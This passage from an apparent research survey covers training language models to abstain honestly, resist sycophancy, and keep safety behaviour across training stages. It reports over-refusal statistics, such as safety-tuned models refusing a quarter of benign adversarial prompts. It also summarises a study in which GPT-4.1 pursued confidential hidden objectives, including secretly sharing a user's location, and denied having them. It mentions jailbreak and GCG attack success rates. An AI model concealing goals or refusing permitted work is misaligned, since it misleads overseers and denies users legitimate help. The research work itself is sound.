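They also trained the model on trivia questions labelled in three ways. When every label was the true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar questions were labelled "I don't know", it abstained more as questions became less familiar. When randomly chosen questions were labelled "I don't know", it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones. The last two datasets had the same number of "I don't know" labels, so the difference came from which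 questions had those labels.

Blind guessing explains why models invent answers to unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't fully explain why Gekhman and colleagues' model lost facts it already knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes those losses mainly to interference, in which new facts disturb stored ones that have similar internal representations. Self-distillation, which limits how far the model's output probabilities drift during training, reduced the problem. Freezing some of the weights also helped when the model didn't need to learn new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related effect, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in contexts where they are irrelevant.

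Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabelling, using a training set in which the model already knew half the answers. They changed the other half to "I don't know". With early stopping, training on the original set gave 43.0% accuracy and no abstentions. After relabelling, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers instead of 43, but 22 wrong ones instead of 57, which most users would probably accept.

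Long answers need a different approach, because a biography may mix facts the model has learned with facts it hasn't. Kang and colleagues used RL with a reward model that scored each correct fact +2 and each incorrect one −3. Reward models can also hallucinate, and overrating false claims does more damage than underrating true ones. When the reward model was trained on samples from GPT-3.5, which had learned facts it had not, it learned to give high rewards to claims it couldn't check. Training it on samples from its own base model avoided this, because those samples mostly contained false claims on unfamiliar topics, which received low rewards. The share of claims in biographies that were true was 47% after ordinary SFT, 53% after RL with the reward model trained on GPT-3.5 samples, and 64% with the one trained on its base model's samples. For film and book plots, the figures were 45%, 54%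 and 80%.

### A worked mixture

Suppose a developer has 1,000 factual questions, and the model can reliably answer 600 of them. It gets 95% of those right and 5% of the rest. The table shows possible results on 100 new questions in the same proportions, with 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know".

| Labels in the training data | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score |
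|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers to all 1,000 | 59 | 41 | 0 | −5 |
| "I don't know" for the 400 unknown, learned perfectly | 57 | 3 | 40 | 105 |
| "I don't know" for the 400 unknown, learned imperfectly | 46 | 10 | 44 | 62 |
| "I don't know" for a random 400 | 35 | 25 | 40 | −3 |

In the imperfect case, the model abstains on 80% of the unknown questions and 20% of the known ones (the over-abstention rate). Random labels are hardly better than no labels, even though the training data has just as many abstentions.

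Grading errors add to over-abstention. If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, four sampled answers have a 24% chance of all being wrong, and the question would then be classed as unknown. With the 12 samples that Kang and colleagues took, the chance is about 1.4%.

The kind of known question also matters. Suppose 400 of the questions are about obscure people, and the model can answer 100 of them but can't tell which. Under SFT, the model minimizes its loss by saying "I don't know" with 75% probability to every obscure question, including those it could answer. Adding 200 obscure questions that it can answer would reduce this to 50%, while adding 200 questions about capital cities would leave it at 75%. Obscure questions that the model can answer serve the same purpose as benign lookalikes in refusal training.

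### How many unanswerable questions to include

Some questions, such as a mathematics problem with a missing number, have no answer. They are convenient for training because the correct label is the same for every model. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini create such problems by altering competition questions, for example by deleting a key fact. They then trained four models by RL on about 40,000 problems, replacing 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of them with unanswerable versions.

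Ordinary RL made the models abstain less. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%. The next table compares training on data with no unanswerable problems and on data with 10% unanswerable problems. The first two columns give the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model said "I don't know", and the others give accuracy on ordinary mathematics.

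| Model | Unanswerable, mathematics | Unanswerable, factual | School problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |

Larger shares raised abstention further but also reduced accuracy more. At a 50% share, average accuracy on the solvable tests fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. The smallest model learned to abstain only when the share was 30% or more.

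The reward helps to explain this pattern. A correct solution to a solvable problem earns 1, "I don't know" earns 1 on an unanswerable problem, and everything else earns 0. Let *u* be the unanswerable share and *s* the model's chance of solving a problem that is solvable. If the model can't tell whether a problem has an answer, attempting it earns (1 − *u*)*s* on average and abstaining earns *u*. Attempting it pays only if

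$$s>\frac{u}{1-u}$$

When 10% of the training problems are unsolvable, abstaining is the better choice only on problems that the model would solve less than 11% of the time. At 30% the threshold rises to 43%, and at 50% the model should abstain whenever it can't tell whether a problem is solvable. A model can escape this trade-off by getting better at spotting missing information, which a weak model can't do. Accuracy at the higher shares may also have fallen because Shi and colleagues replaced solvable problems with unsolvable ones instead of adding to them, which left fewer solvable problems to train on.

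They take the factual results as evidence that the models learned to judge the limits of their own knowledge. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all 1,032 factual questions were unanswerable. A model that said "I don't know" to every one would have scored 100%. The solvable tests were all in mathematics or physics, so they could not show whether the models also abstained on factual questions they could have answered. A manual check also found that about 13% of the training problems altered by o3-mini were faulty, and any that still had an answer would have taught the model to abstain when it should have answered.

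*Omni-Persona* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a 3-billion-parameter model that handles text, images and sound and has to recall details about a user. When trained without unanswerable examples, the model correctly abstained 0.6% of the time. Training on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable examples raised this to 63.0%, but the model recalled fewer details it should have known. The paper favours using fewer unanswerable examples than answerable ones.

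A penalty for wrong answers can have the same effect as a larger unanswerable share. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct earned 1 for a correct answer to a school mathematics problem, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If its accuracy is *p*, answering is worth *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, so it breaks even at

$$\lambda^*=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The model began with an accuracy of 70.1%, which gives a threshold of 2.34. It kept answering when the penalty was below this threshold. When the penalty was four times the threshold, it stopped answering entirely within 80 steps, almost certainly even on problems it could have solved every time. When the penalty was 25% above the threshold, it kept answering because its accuracy rose past the break-even point for that penalty, about 75%, within 40 steps. The outcome depended on whether the model learned to solve problems faster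 than it learned to give up.

This threshold depends on the mix of easy and hard problems. If half of the problems were ones the model solved 95% of the time, its average accuracy would start at about 83% and the threshold would double to 4.7. A developer who wants a heavy penalty for false answers could therefore start with easier problems, though *Honesty Is a Race* varied the penalty and kept the problems the same.

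Models trained to abstain can lose many correct answers. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on questions that came with retrieved documents, only some of which were answerable. Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to abstain, did so on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it came from. But it attempted only 43.6% of about 700 answerable questions. The original model correctly answered 43.2% of the ones Trust-Align skipped, so Trust-Align was not just avoiding hard questions, and the training lost roughly 170 correct answers. Another fine-tuned model, Abstain-R1 3B, abstained on 87.7% of unanswerable questions and still attempted 73.1% of answerable ones. *DeclineCraft* concludes that such training moves models along the trade-off between abstaining on unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones, without improving on it.

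Test prompts can distort these rates. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that on some logic tests, models often chose "Unknown" when it was added to the list of options, and also often chose a random word added in its place. Shi and colleagues included with every question an instruction about when to say "I don't know", so their models might abstain less without it. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers 20 datasets, found that increasing model size had almost no effect on abstention and that training for reasoning made it worse.

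### Easy-to-hard order for honesty

Fewer experiments test the order of easy and hard cases than test their proportion. The most useful test of order comes from *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), which trained Qwen3-1.7B for conversations in which the user reveals a problem bit by bit. The model earned reward for solving the problem and for abstaining when it could not yet be solved. The last stage of training was in random order, and a setting called ρ controlled how soon the model reached that stage.

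| Schedule | Steps before random order | Conversation score | Abstention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| Random order throughout | 0 | 63.2 | 57.8 |
| Curriculum, ρ = 0.6 | 40 | 40.9 | 47.6 |
| Curriculum, ρ = 0.7 | 70 | 62.1 | 60.7 |
| Curriculum, ρ = 0.8 | 90 | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| Curriculum, ρ = 0.9 | 470 | 72.2 | 66.4 |
| Curriculum, ρ = 1.0 | Over 1,000 | 65.6 | 64.3 |

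The best schedules beat random order by about 9 points on both scores. However, most of the improvement in abstention occurred without a curriculum and presumably came from the reward. Forty steps of curriculum also did far worse than none, while 90 steps did far better. There is no obvious reason to expect this pattern from easy-first order, so the training may be unstable, and it would take several runs per schedule to trust a difference of 9 points.

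Two other curricula target false statements, but their results are harder to interpret. *Teaching with Lies* (2025) used DPO to train models to detect hallucinations in other text. Replacing randomly selected false answers with vetted ones of increasing difficulty raised a 1-billion-parameter model's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.528 to 0.664 on a medical test. Because this changed both the examples and their order, the gain may not be due to the order alone. A model that is better at detecting false statements also won't necessarily make fewer of them.

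*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) trained models that describe images on easy, then middle, then hard pairs. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 56.0% to 29.1% after the easy stage, 26.5% after the middle one and 21.4% after the hard one. More than three quarters of the drop came in the easy stage. Each later stage also added more training, so we can't conclude from these figures that the order helped.

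### Resisting a user who is wrong

Sycophancy means agreeing with the user against the evidence. A model may do this even when it can answer the question correctly, so training it on more facts wouldn't help. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used the model's behaviour on easy prompts to correct its behaviour on hard ones. They recorded its answer to a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?", then added a sentence in which the user favoured a wrong option and used SFT to train the model to give its original answer. This method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), came from earlier work. In their own variant, activation consistency training (ACT), they trained the model's internal activations on the prompt with the user's opinion to match those on the plain question.

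They compared both methods with DPO and with SFT on older answers from GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which each model did not choose the wrong answer the user suggested.

| Model | Before | SFT, old answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.8 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
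| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 73.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

Consistency training helped the Gemma models a good deal and Gemini only slightly. It barely affected accuracy on the same questions without the pressure, whereas training on the GPT-3.5 answers cut Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%.

In both training and testing, though, the user always favoured a wrong option. A model could do well by learning never to pick what the user suggests. The plain questions wouldn't reveal this habit, because they contain no suggestion. A fair test would include prompts where the user favours the right option, the equivalent of adversarial benign prompts. The training already gives some protection, since the model's own original answer is sometimes the wrong option the user favours, but such cases are probably rare.

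Irpan and colleagues also applied the methods to jailbreaks. They trained separate models on prompts that the model refused when plain but answered when disguised. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in per cent.

| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Over-refusal, plain | Over-refusal, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
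| SFT, old answers | 11.2 | 13.9 | 17.4 | 12.5 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 16.3 | 36.2 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 4.8 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 22.1 | 26.9 |

BCT stopped most jailbreaks, but the model also refused over a quarter of the adversarial benign prompts. This result probably differs from the sycophancy result because every jailbreak example had a refusal as its target, while the right answer to a multiple-choice question varies. Irpan and colleagues left out benign prompts to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would fix the over-refusal. The over-refusal tests had only 86 plain and 105 adversarial prompts.

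### From easy admissions to hard ones

A developer can write thousands of simple honesty examples but can't anticipate every situation in which a model might deceive someone, so it would help if training on the simple examples carried over to other situations. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested this with GPT-4.1 and 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct answer and once with a false one, for a total of 770 examples. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly, either confirming the correct answer or admitting the mistake.

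The test was much harder. The model worked through tasks of 20 to 150 turns. Its instructions included a second objective that it was told to keep confidential, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, or sharing the user's location with an outside address. The researchers questioned the model afterwards.

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model nearly always admitted having one, with an F1 score of 0.98, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. Giving the model an innocent cover story made no difference on three of the four tasks.

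This is strong evidence that honesty can carry over from low-pressure cases to high-pressure ones, and the balanced data probably helped prevent false confessions. But the training did not make the model less likely to pursue the hidden objective. The objective was also written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to report text it could read. A model that had picked up a bad objective during training might not be able to describe it. Li, Phuong and Tan used only easy examples and a single training run, so their results don't show whether adding a few hard confessions to the mixture would have recovered the missing details.

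### Which lessons carry over from refusal training

The clearest shared lesson is that a model will overuse any response that the training data rewards too often, whether that is refusing, abstaining or perhaps disagreeing with the user. Refusal researchers have directly tested the remedy of adding harmless requests that look harmful. The honesty experiments described here varied the number of unanswerable questions, but none compared answerable questions that look unanswerable with an equal number of ordinary answerable ones. Shi and colleagues' dataset would make this comparison easy because every unanswerable problem in it has a solvable original, so a developer could train on both versions together.

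The source of the target answers matters in both settings, though less consistently for refusals. In Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, old answers from a weaker model did serious damage. In their jailbreak experiment, old answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash led to less over-refusal than the newer model's own answers. Irpan and colleagues suggest Gemini 2.0 Flash may not have been outdated enough to cause harm.

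Advice about the hardest examples in refusal training doesn't transfer so easily to honesty training. Even a small model can refuse a very hard harmful prompt, but no model can give a true answer that it doesn't know, and training on such answers teaches it to guess. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) groups several remedies under the name "knowledge-aligned" fine-tuning, which keeps the training answers within what the model already knows. Changing the training answer for an unknown question to "I don't know" gives the model a target it can learn without guessing, and the hardest questions then become useful for teaching it where its knowledge ends.

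## Choosing when safety data enters training

Developers also decide when in training to use safety data. Pretraining comes first, followed by post-training (some combination of SFT, DPO and RL). Other people may then fine-tune the finished model. Most developers leave safety to post-training. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argue for starting in pretraining because unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. But later training can overwrite earlier training, so there is also a reason to put safety data last. Experiments give some support to both views, and the choice depends largely on whether anyone will train the model again.

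### Starting at different points in pretraining

The most direct test of timing is *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens of educational web text, code, mathematics and synthetic text. They used three interventions from Maini and colleagues:

- A language model rewrote harmful passages to keep the facts but explain the risks.
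- The most harmful passages became conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why.
- A special tag, inserted at random points in harmful text, taught the model to associate such text with the tag.

The tags also allow a cautious text generation method called SafeBeam. It keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the five that the model is most likely to follow with the tag.

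The interventions began after 0%, 20% or 60% of the pretraining tokens, or never. Until they began, a model trained only on text rated safe, so the "never" model saw filtered text throughout, unlike a model in ordinary pretraining. All the models then had the same post-training, which included WildJailbreak, followed by one pass through a set of school mathematics problems to imitate a customer's harmless fine-tuning.

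Sam and colleagues measured attack success at each stage, using both ordinary decoding (a random choice among the ten most likely tokens) and SafeBeam. They also tried the GCG attack, optimised separately against each model. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success. The researchers plot the rates but don't give exact numbers, so the rankings are clearer than the sizes of the differences.

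| Test | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Timing made the clearest difference after the mathematics fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language and facts first, and that very early safety data may teach it shallow rules. SafeBeam depends on an accurate link between the tag and harmful text, and more training should strengthen that link. This strengthening does not explain the GCG result, where SafeBeam worked better with a later start.

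With ordinary decoding, the models that received safety data early (starting at 0% or 20% of training) refused slightly fewer everyday requests. With SafeBeam they refused slightly more, although a larger share of their remaining answers was helpful. Sam and colleagues did not report how often the models refused adversarial benign prompts. Scores on general ability tests hardly changed.

Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate safe web text from unsafe text. The probes did slightly better on models that received safety data earlier, and much better if those models had also trained with tags. This may mean that the models represent harm more distinctly. However, predicting the tag is almost the same task as the probe's, so a model with more practice at it should do well on this test even if it behaves no more safely.

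### Separating timing from quantity

An earlier start also meant more safety data. The interventions were active for all 600 billion tokens with a 0% start, 480 billion with a 20% start and 240 billion with a 60% start. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that more intervention data did not consistently make the models safer. They take this as a sign that timing matters as well as quantity.

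Their reply rules out the simplest alternative, that more safety data is always better, but some intermediate amount could still be best. If interventions over 600 billion tokens are too many, a 20% or 60% start would do better even if timing had no effect. A fairer test would spread the intervention data from the 60% run evenly over all of pretraining. The study also seems to have only one pretrained model per condition, since the SafeBeam results have no variation between repeats. Some differences between neighbouring starting points may therefore be due to chance.

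According to the paper's abstract, starting safety interventions earlier is generally better. For ordinary decoding, the results fit the weaker claim that the interventions help but don't need to begin at the start of pretraining.

The 2026 research proposal *exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, posted on the funding site Manifund, describes an experiment that would hold the quantity of data fixed. The applicants would save a model at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of pretraining, train each saved copy on the same 8 million tokens of material about a chosen value, and then finish pretraining. They would repeat the later stages with several random seeds. A larger version would put the models through full post-training and then fine-tune some of them on harmful examples.

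### Mixing post-training data into pretraining

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) ran a test with a fixed quantity of data in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, though on music and chemistry instead of safety. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on writing about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. They used the loss on held-out music text to measure how much each model had forgotten.

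One experiment varied how much of the music data went into pretraining, from none to all of it, and then post-trained every model on music until it stopped improving. The models were then about equally good at music, so a developer who tested them only at that stage would have seen no benefit from early exposure. After later training on chemistry, however, the models that had seen more music data in pretraining had forgotten less about music.

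Models with early exposure had also trained on more music data in total, so in a second experiment each model trained on every music example exactly once, either in pretraining or in post-training. Moving examples into pretraining made a model worse at music immediately after post-training but better at it after the chemistry stage. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is best to divide the examples between pretraining and post-training. This experiment gives stronger evidence for an effect of timing than the safety experiment does, because the amount of music data stayed the same.

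Early exposure also helped in models with one billion parameters and when the post-training data taught instruction following. In the smaller models, the benefit grew when post-training included 1% general web text or used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

Feng and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network. In such a network, the strength of a feature is the product *ab* of one weight from each layer. If the data calls for a strength of β, gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights at rates proportional to

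$$\frac{da}{dt}=b(\beta-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a(\beta-ab)$$

If both weights are zero, neither can change. A feature that pretraining never formed therefore stays absent during post-training, and the network has to learn the new task by altering features it also uses for other things. Later fine-tuning can overwrite those shared features. If a share α of the pretraining data requires the feature, its target strength in pretraining is αβ instead of zero. A small α can be enough to form the feature if β is large. Later training on data that does not use the feature then does not change it.

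By analogy, fine-tuning a model on mathematics might preserve a feature that the model uses only to recognise harmful requests, because mathematics problems contain no such requests. Fine-tuning on harmful answers would use the feature and could change it. Real networks are not linear, and few of their features are completely absent from the fine-tuning data, so the analogy can explain how early exposure could help but is a poor guide to how much. The experiments did not measure refusals or test later fine-tuning by DPO or RL.

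### Pretraining order and selective refusal

The order of pretraining data may also affect over-refusal. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) studied data order in two-layer networks trained to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string. The networks had to infer which symbol to copy from four solved examples in each prompt. In balanced training, the two tasks were equally common throughout. Unbalanced training began with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an even mix. All 100 unbalanced networks learned both tasks, compared with 22 of the 100 balanced ones. Most of the other 78 memorised their training examples.

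The researchers then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one task and keep doing the other. The balanced networks often refused the permitted task too, especially early in fine-tuning, while the unbalanced ones rarely did. The balanced networks ran both tasks through one pathway, so training them to refuse one task interfered with the other. Disabling the second attention layer in balanced networks cut accuracy to 52% on copying the first symbol and 43% on copying the last. In an unbalanced network, it cut accuracy on copying the first symbol to 2% but left accuracy on copying the last at 99%.

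Unbalanced training also changed the proportions, because one task made up about 70% of the examples overall. A second experiment mostly avoids this problem. Bruijns and colleagues invented a language with rules, such as one that anyone named Bob must be a builder. Sentences that broke the rules made up either a steady 40% of the pretraining data or a share that rose from 5% to 80%, which gives about the same total. All the networks then trained on valid sentences only. Both groups hardly ever broke the rules in free writing, but when a prompt tested a rule directly, the networks that had started with mostly valid sentences were less likely to break it.

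Sam and colleagues' delayed starts also began with only safe text and added material about harm later. The parallel is loose because their later data warned against harm instead of giving bad examples. A language model also learns far more than two tasks, and much of its over-refusal occurs on benign prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. Bruijns and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may not appear in larger models.

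### Safety tuning before or after capability tuning

Developers who start from an existing pretrained model can still choose the order of the later training stages. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of this choice in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on one safety task and one capability task, in both orders, for nine pairs of tasks. Most tasks had about 2,240 training examples, and each result is an average of three runs.

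The task trained first always lost more accuracy when it was the safety task. A safety task lost an average of 17.9 points when capability training followed it, compared with 3.8 points for a capability task followed by safety training. The next table shows final accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three capability tasks.

| Safety task | Safety, tuned first | Safety, tuned last | Capability, safety first | Capability, safety last |
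|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic statements | 74.9 | 90.7 | 69.5 | 66.4 |
| Questions that invite stereotypes | 63.4 | 97.9 | 69.5 | 61.1 |
| Replying well to criticism of an unsafe remark | 94.7 | 97.8 | 68.7 | 69.7 |

Putting safety last gave much better safety scores for a modest loss of capability. But scores for replying to criticism, the safety task most like ordinary conversation, changed little with the order. The other two safety tasks, both question-answering, lost the most accuracy when the capability task that followed had a similar answer format. Accuracy on the stereotype questions, which have lettered options, fell by 43 and 47 points after training on other lettered questions and by 14 points after training on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy on toxic statements, which have two possible answers, fell by 38 points after the yes-or-no questions and by 4 to 7 points after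 the lettered ones.

Later training may have overwritten the model's tendency to choose "can't answer", as well as anything specific to safety. "Can't answer" was the right choice for about half of the stereotype questions in the training data, because they lacked the information needed to answer them. After training on lettered questions that always had a definite answer, the model scored 51% to 55%. It would get about that score on a similar mix of questions if its only change were to stop choosing "can't answer".

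Ung and colleagues offer a more general explanation based on the shape of the loss. Suppose that the first stage ends near a minimum and the second stage then moves the weights by a vector *d*. The rise in the first task's loss, *R*, is then roughly

$$R\approx\frac{d^{\top}Hd}{2}\le\frac{\lambda\,\lVert d\rVert^2}{2}$$

Here *H* describes the curvature of the first task's loss and λ is the largest curvature in any direction. Forgetting is worse if the minimum is sharp or the second stage moves the weights far. The two question-answering safety tasks had the sharpest minima, and curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting. With so few tasks, that figure is only suggestive. The formula also implies that a lower learning rate in the second stage should reduce forgetting, and lowering it did reduce forgetting.

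An average can hide losses for particular groups. After each of the three capability tasks, the model's ability to recognise toxicity fell most for statements about Muslims.

### Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Developers often run SFT first, then DPO, then RL. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons about RL, explains why. SFT takes little compute, and there is nothing to grade in RL until the model can produce valid attempts. Safety preferences should come before RL because training hard on task success might otherwise weaken a guardrail for a slightly higher completion rate.

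This argument is sensible, but order alone cannot solve the problem. If the RL reward ignores safety, a model can still raise its reward by abandoning a guardrail it learned earlier. Earlier safety training helps mainly when the developer penalises drift from the starting model, because the starting model is then safe. A safety reward during RL would address the problem more directly. The longer RL run of Olmo 3's Think model also showed that later RL doesn't always weaken refusals.

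Sun and colleagues tested whether SFT before safety RL helps. Their SFT warm-up used 100 harmful prompts, with target answers that assessed the request, refused it and offered a safe alternative. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with and without the warm-up. After 20 RL steps, the training reward was 0.75 with it and 0.42 without it. The gap narrowed to 0.12 at step 60, then widened to 0.17 by step 100, when the rewards were 0.89 and 0.72. The warm-up taught the kind of reasoning that earns a high reward, so an early lead is unsurprising. These are also training rewards, so a higher reward may not mean the model is safer on new prompts.

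The results for larger models suggest that SFT contributed less to safety as model size increased. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on WildJailbreak.

| Model size | Before safety training | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.0 | 86.8 | 98.0 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 64.0 | 98.4 |
| 14 billion | 56.0 | 58.8 | 100.0 |

SFT might still have prepared the larger models for RL without making them much safer by itself, but Sun and colleagues compared training with and without the SFT warm-up only on the smallest model. SFT can also go on too long. Kim and colleagues stopped it early to keep the model's answers varied, which they found crucial for the later RL.

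### Safety training before or after reasoning training

Many developers now add a stage that teaches a model to reason at length before answering. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) found in *Beyond SFT* that reasoning models can be much less safe than chat models of the same size. On prompts about deception, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 0.35 for safety on a scale from 0 to 1, while the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.91. DeepSeek did not build its model from that chat model, so the gap doesn't prove that reasoning training erased earlier safety training. A more useful comparison is within one model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.90 with its reasoning mode off and 0.71 with it on. This suggests that its safety training did not fully carry over to long reasoning.

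This is an argument for doing at least some safety training after reasoning training, though the model may lose some of its reasoning ability. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu tried several kinds of safety training on finished reasoning models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused on AIR-Bench and accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Safety training added | DeepSeek 7B: refused | DeepSeek 7B: mathematics | Qwen3-8B: refused | Qwen3-8B: mathematics |
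|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 46.3 | 40 | 74.2 |
| SFT on SafeChain data | 25 | 42.6 | 29 | 67.6 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 data | 41 | 39.6 | 43 | 60.1 |
| SFT on STAR-1 data | 59 | 46.9 | 51 | 74.7 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 66 | 49.5 | 58 | 75.2 |

The damage to reasoning depended heavily on the data. SFT on R2D-R1 lowered Qwen3-8B's mathematics score by 14 points and raised refusals by only 3 points, while SFT on STAR-1 did not lower the mathematics score. RL on the same STAR-1 prompts produced the most refusals on both models. However, AIR-Bench counts refusals as safe and the study did not measure over-refusal, so some of the gain may come from refusing too readily.

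Sun and colleagues measured over-refusal after adding safety RL to DeepSeek's 7B model. Average over-refusal across three tests rose from 4.7% to 47.7% without benign training prompts and to 22.3% with them.

To protect reasoning, they mixed mathematics, coding and general problems into the safety stage. They also altered any safety update that worked against the reasoning update. If *g*ₛ is the gradient for safety and *g*ᵣ the gradient for reasoning, the method replaces *g*ₛ with

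$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

The formula changes the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient, by removing the part that points against reasoning. On the 7B model, this kept the score on a mathematics test at about 93%, compared with 90.6% when the safety stage contained no reasoning problems. The score on a coding test still fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, though it fell further, to 30.1%, without the reasoning problems. Sun and colleagues describe the loss of reasoning ability as effectively eliminated, which is too strong for coding on the 7B model.

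Neither group trained a matching model with the safety stage before the reasoning stage. Their results show that safety training can work well after reasoning training, but they don't show how much worse the reverse order would be.

### Early, last or both

A developer who keeps a model's weights private and controls its final training stage has good reason to put safety training near the end. Averaged over Ung and colleagues' nine pairs, safety accuracy was 95% with safety last and 78% with safety first, though capability was 3.5 points lower with safety last. Repeating late safety training also takes much less compute than repeating pretraining. Each of Sam and colleagues' pretraining runs took about a week on 32 high-end GPUs, even for a small model, so a developer could not easily try several versions at full scale.

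Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and the developer can't step in when they do. This makes early safety data more attractive, because in experiments by Sam and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues, early exposure mattered most after another round of fine-tuning. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues propose going further by regularly inserting short safety reflections into pretraining text, so that the model learns to monitor the safety of the preceding text.

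Early safety data supplements safety post-training but is a poor substitute for it. Sam and colleagues gave all their models safety post-training before the mathematics stage, and in Feng and colleagues' experiment, dividing a fixed budget between the two stages worked best. The benefit of early data may also fade. Manifund's applicants cite OpenAI research from 2026 in which later post-training weakened alignment that a model had learned earlier. Both fine-tuning experiments used harmless data, so they provide little evidence about what happens when someone deliberately trains a model to be harmful.

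A company may let customers fine-tune its finished model on the company's servers. Because the company runs that fine-tuning, it can still add safety examples to each customer's data.

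## Mixing safety data into later fine-tuning

Adding safety examples to a customer's fine-tuning data is called replay, and it is the standard way to keep earlier safety training from fading. Replay is useful because even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak's test prompts rose from 10.5% to 22.9%.

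Training settings also affect how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks and found that raising the learning rate tenfold made them much less safe. The higher rate usually improved task scores too, so a customer who checks only those scores has a reason to choose the more harmful setting.

### What a 10% share means

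Researchers define the amount of replay in different ways. Fang and colleagues fix the total number of examples, so each safety example replaces a task example. Zhang and colleagues keep all the task examples and add safety examples, usually one for every 100. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, also add safety examples, 500 for every 5,000 task examples.

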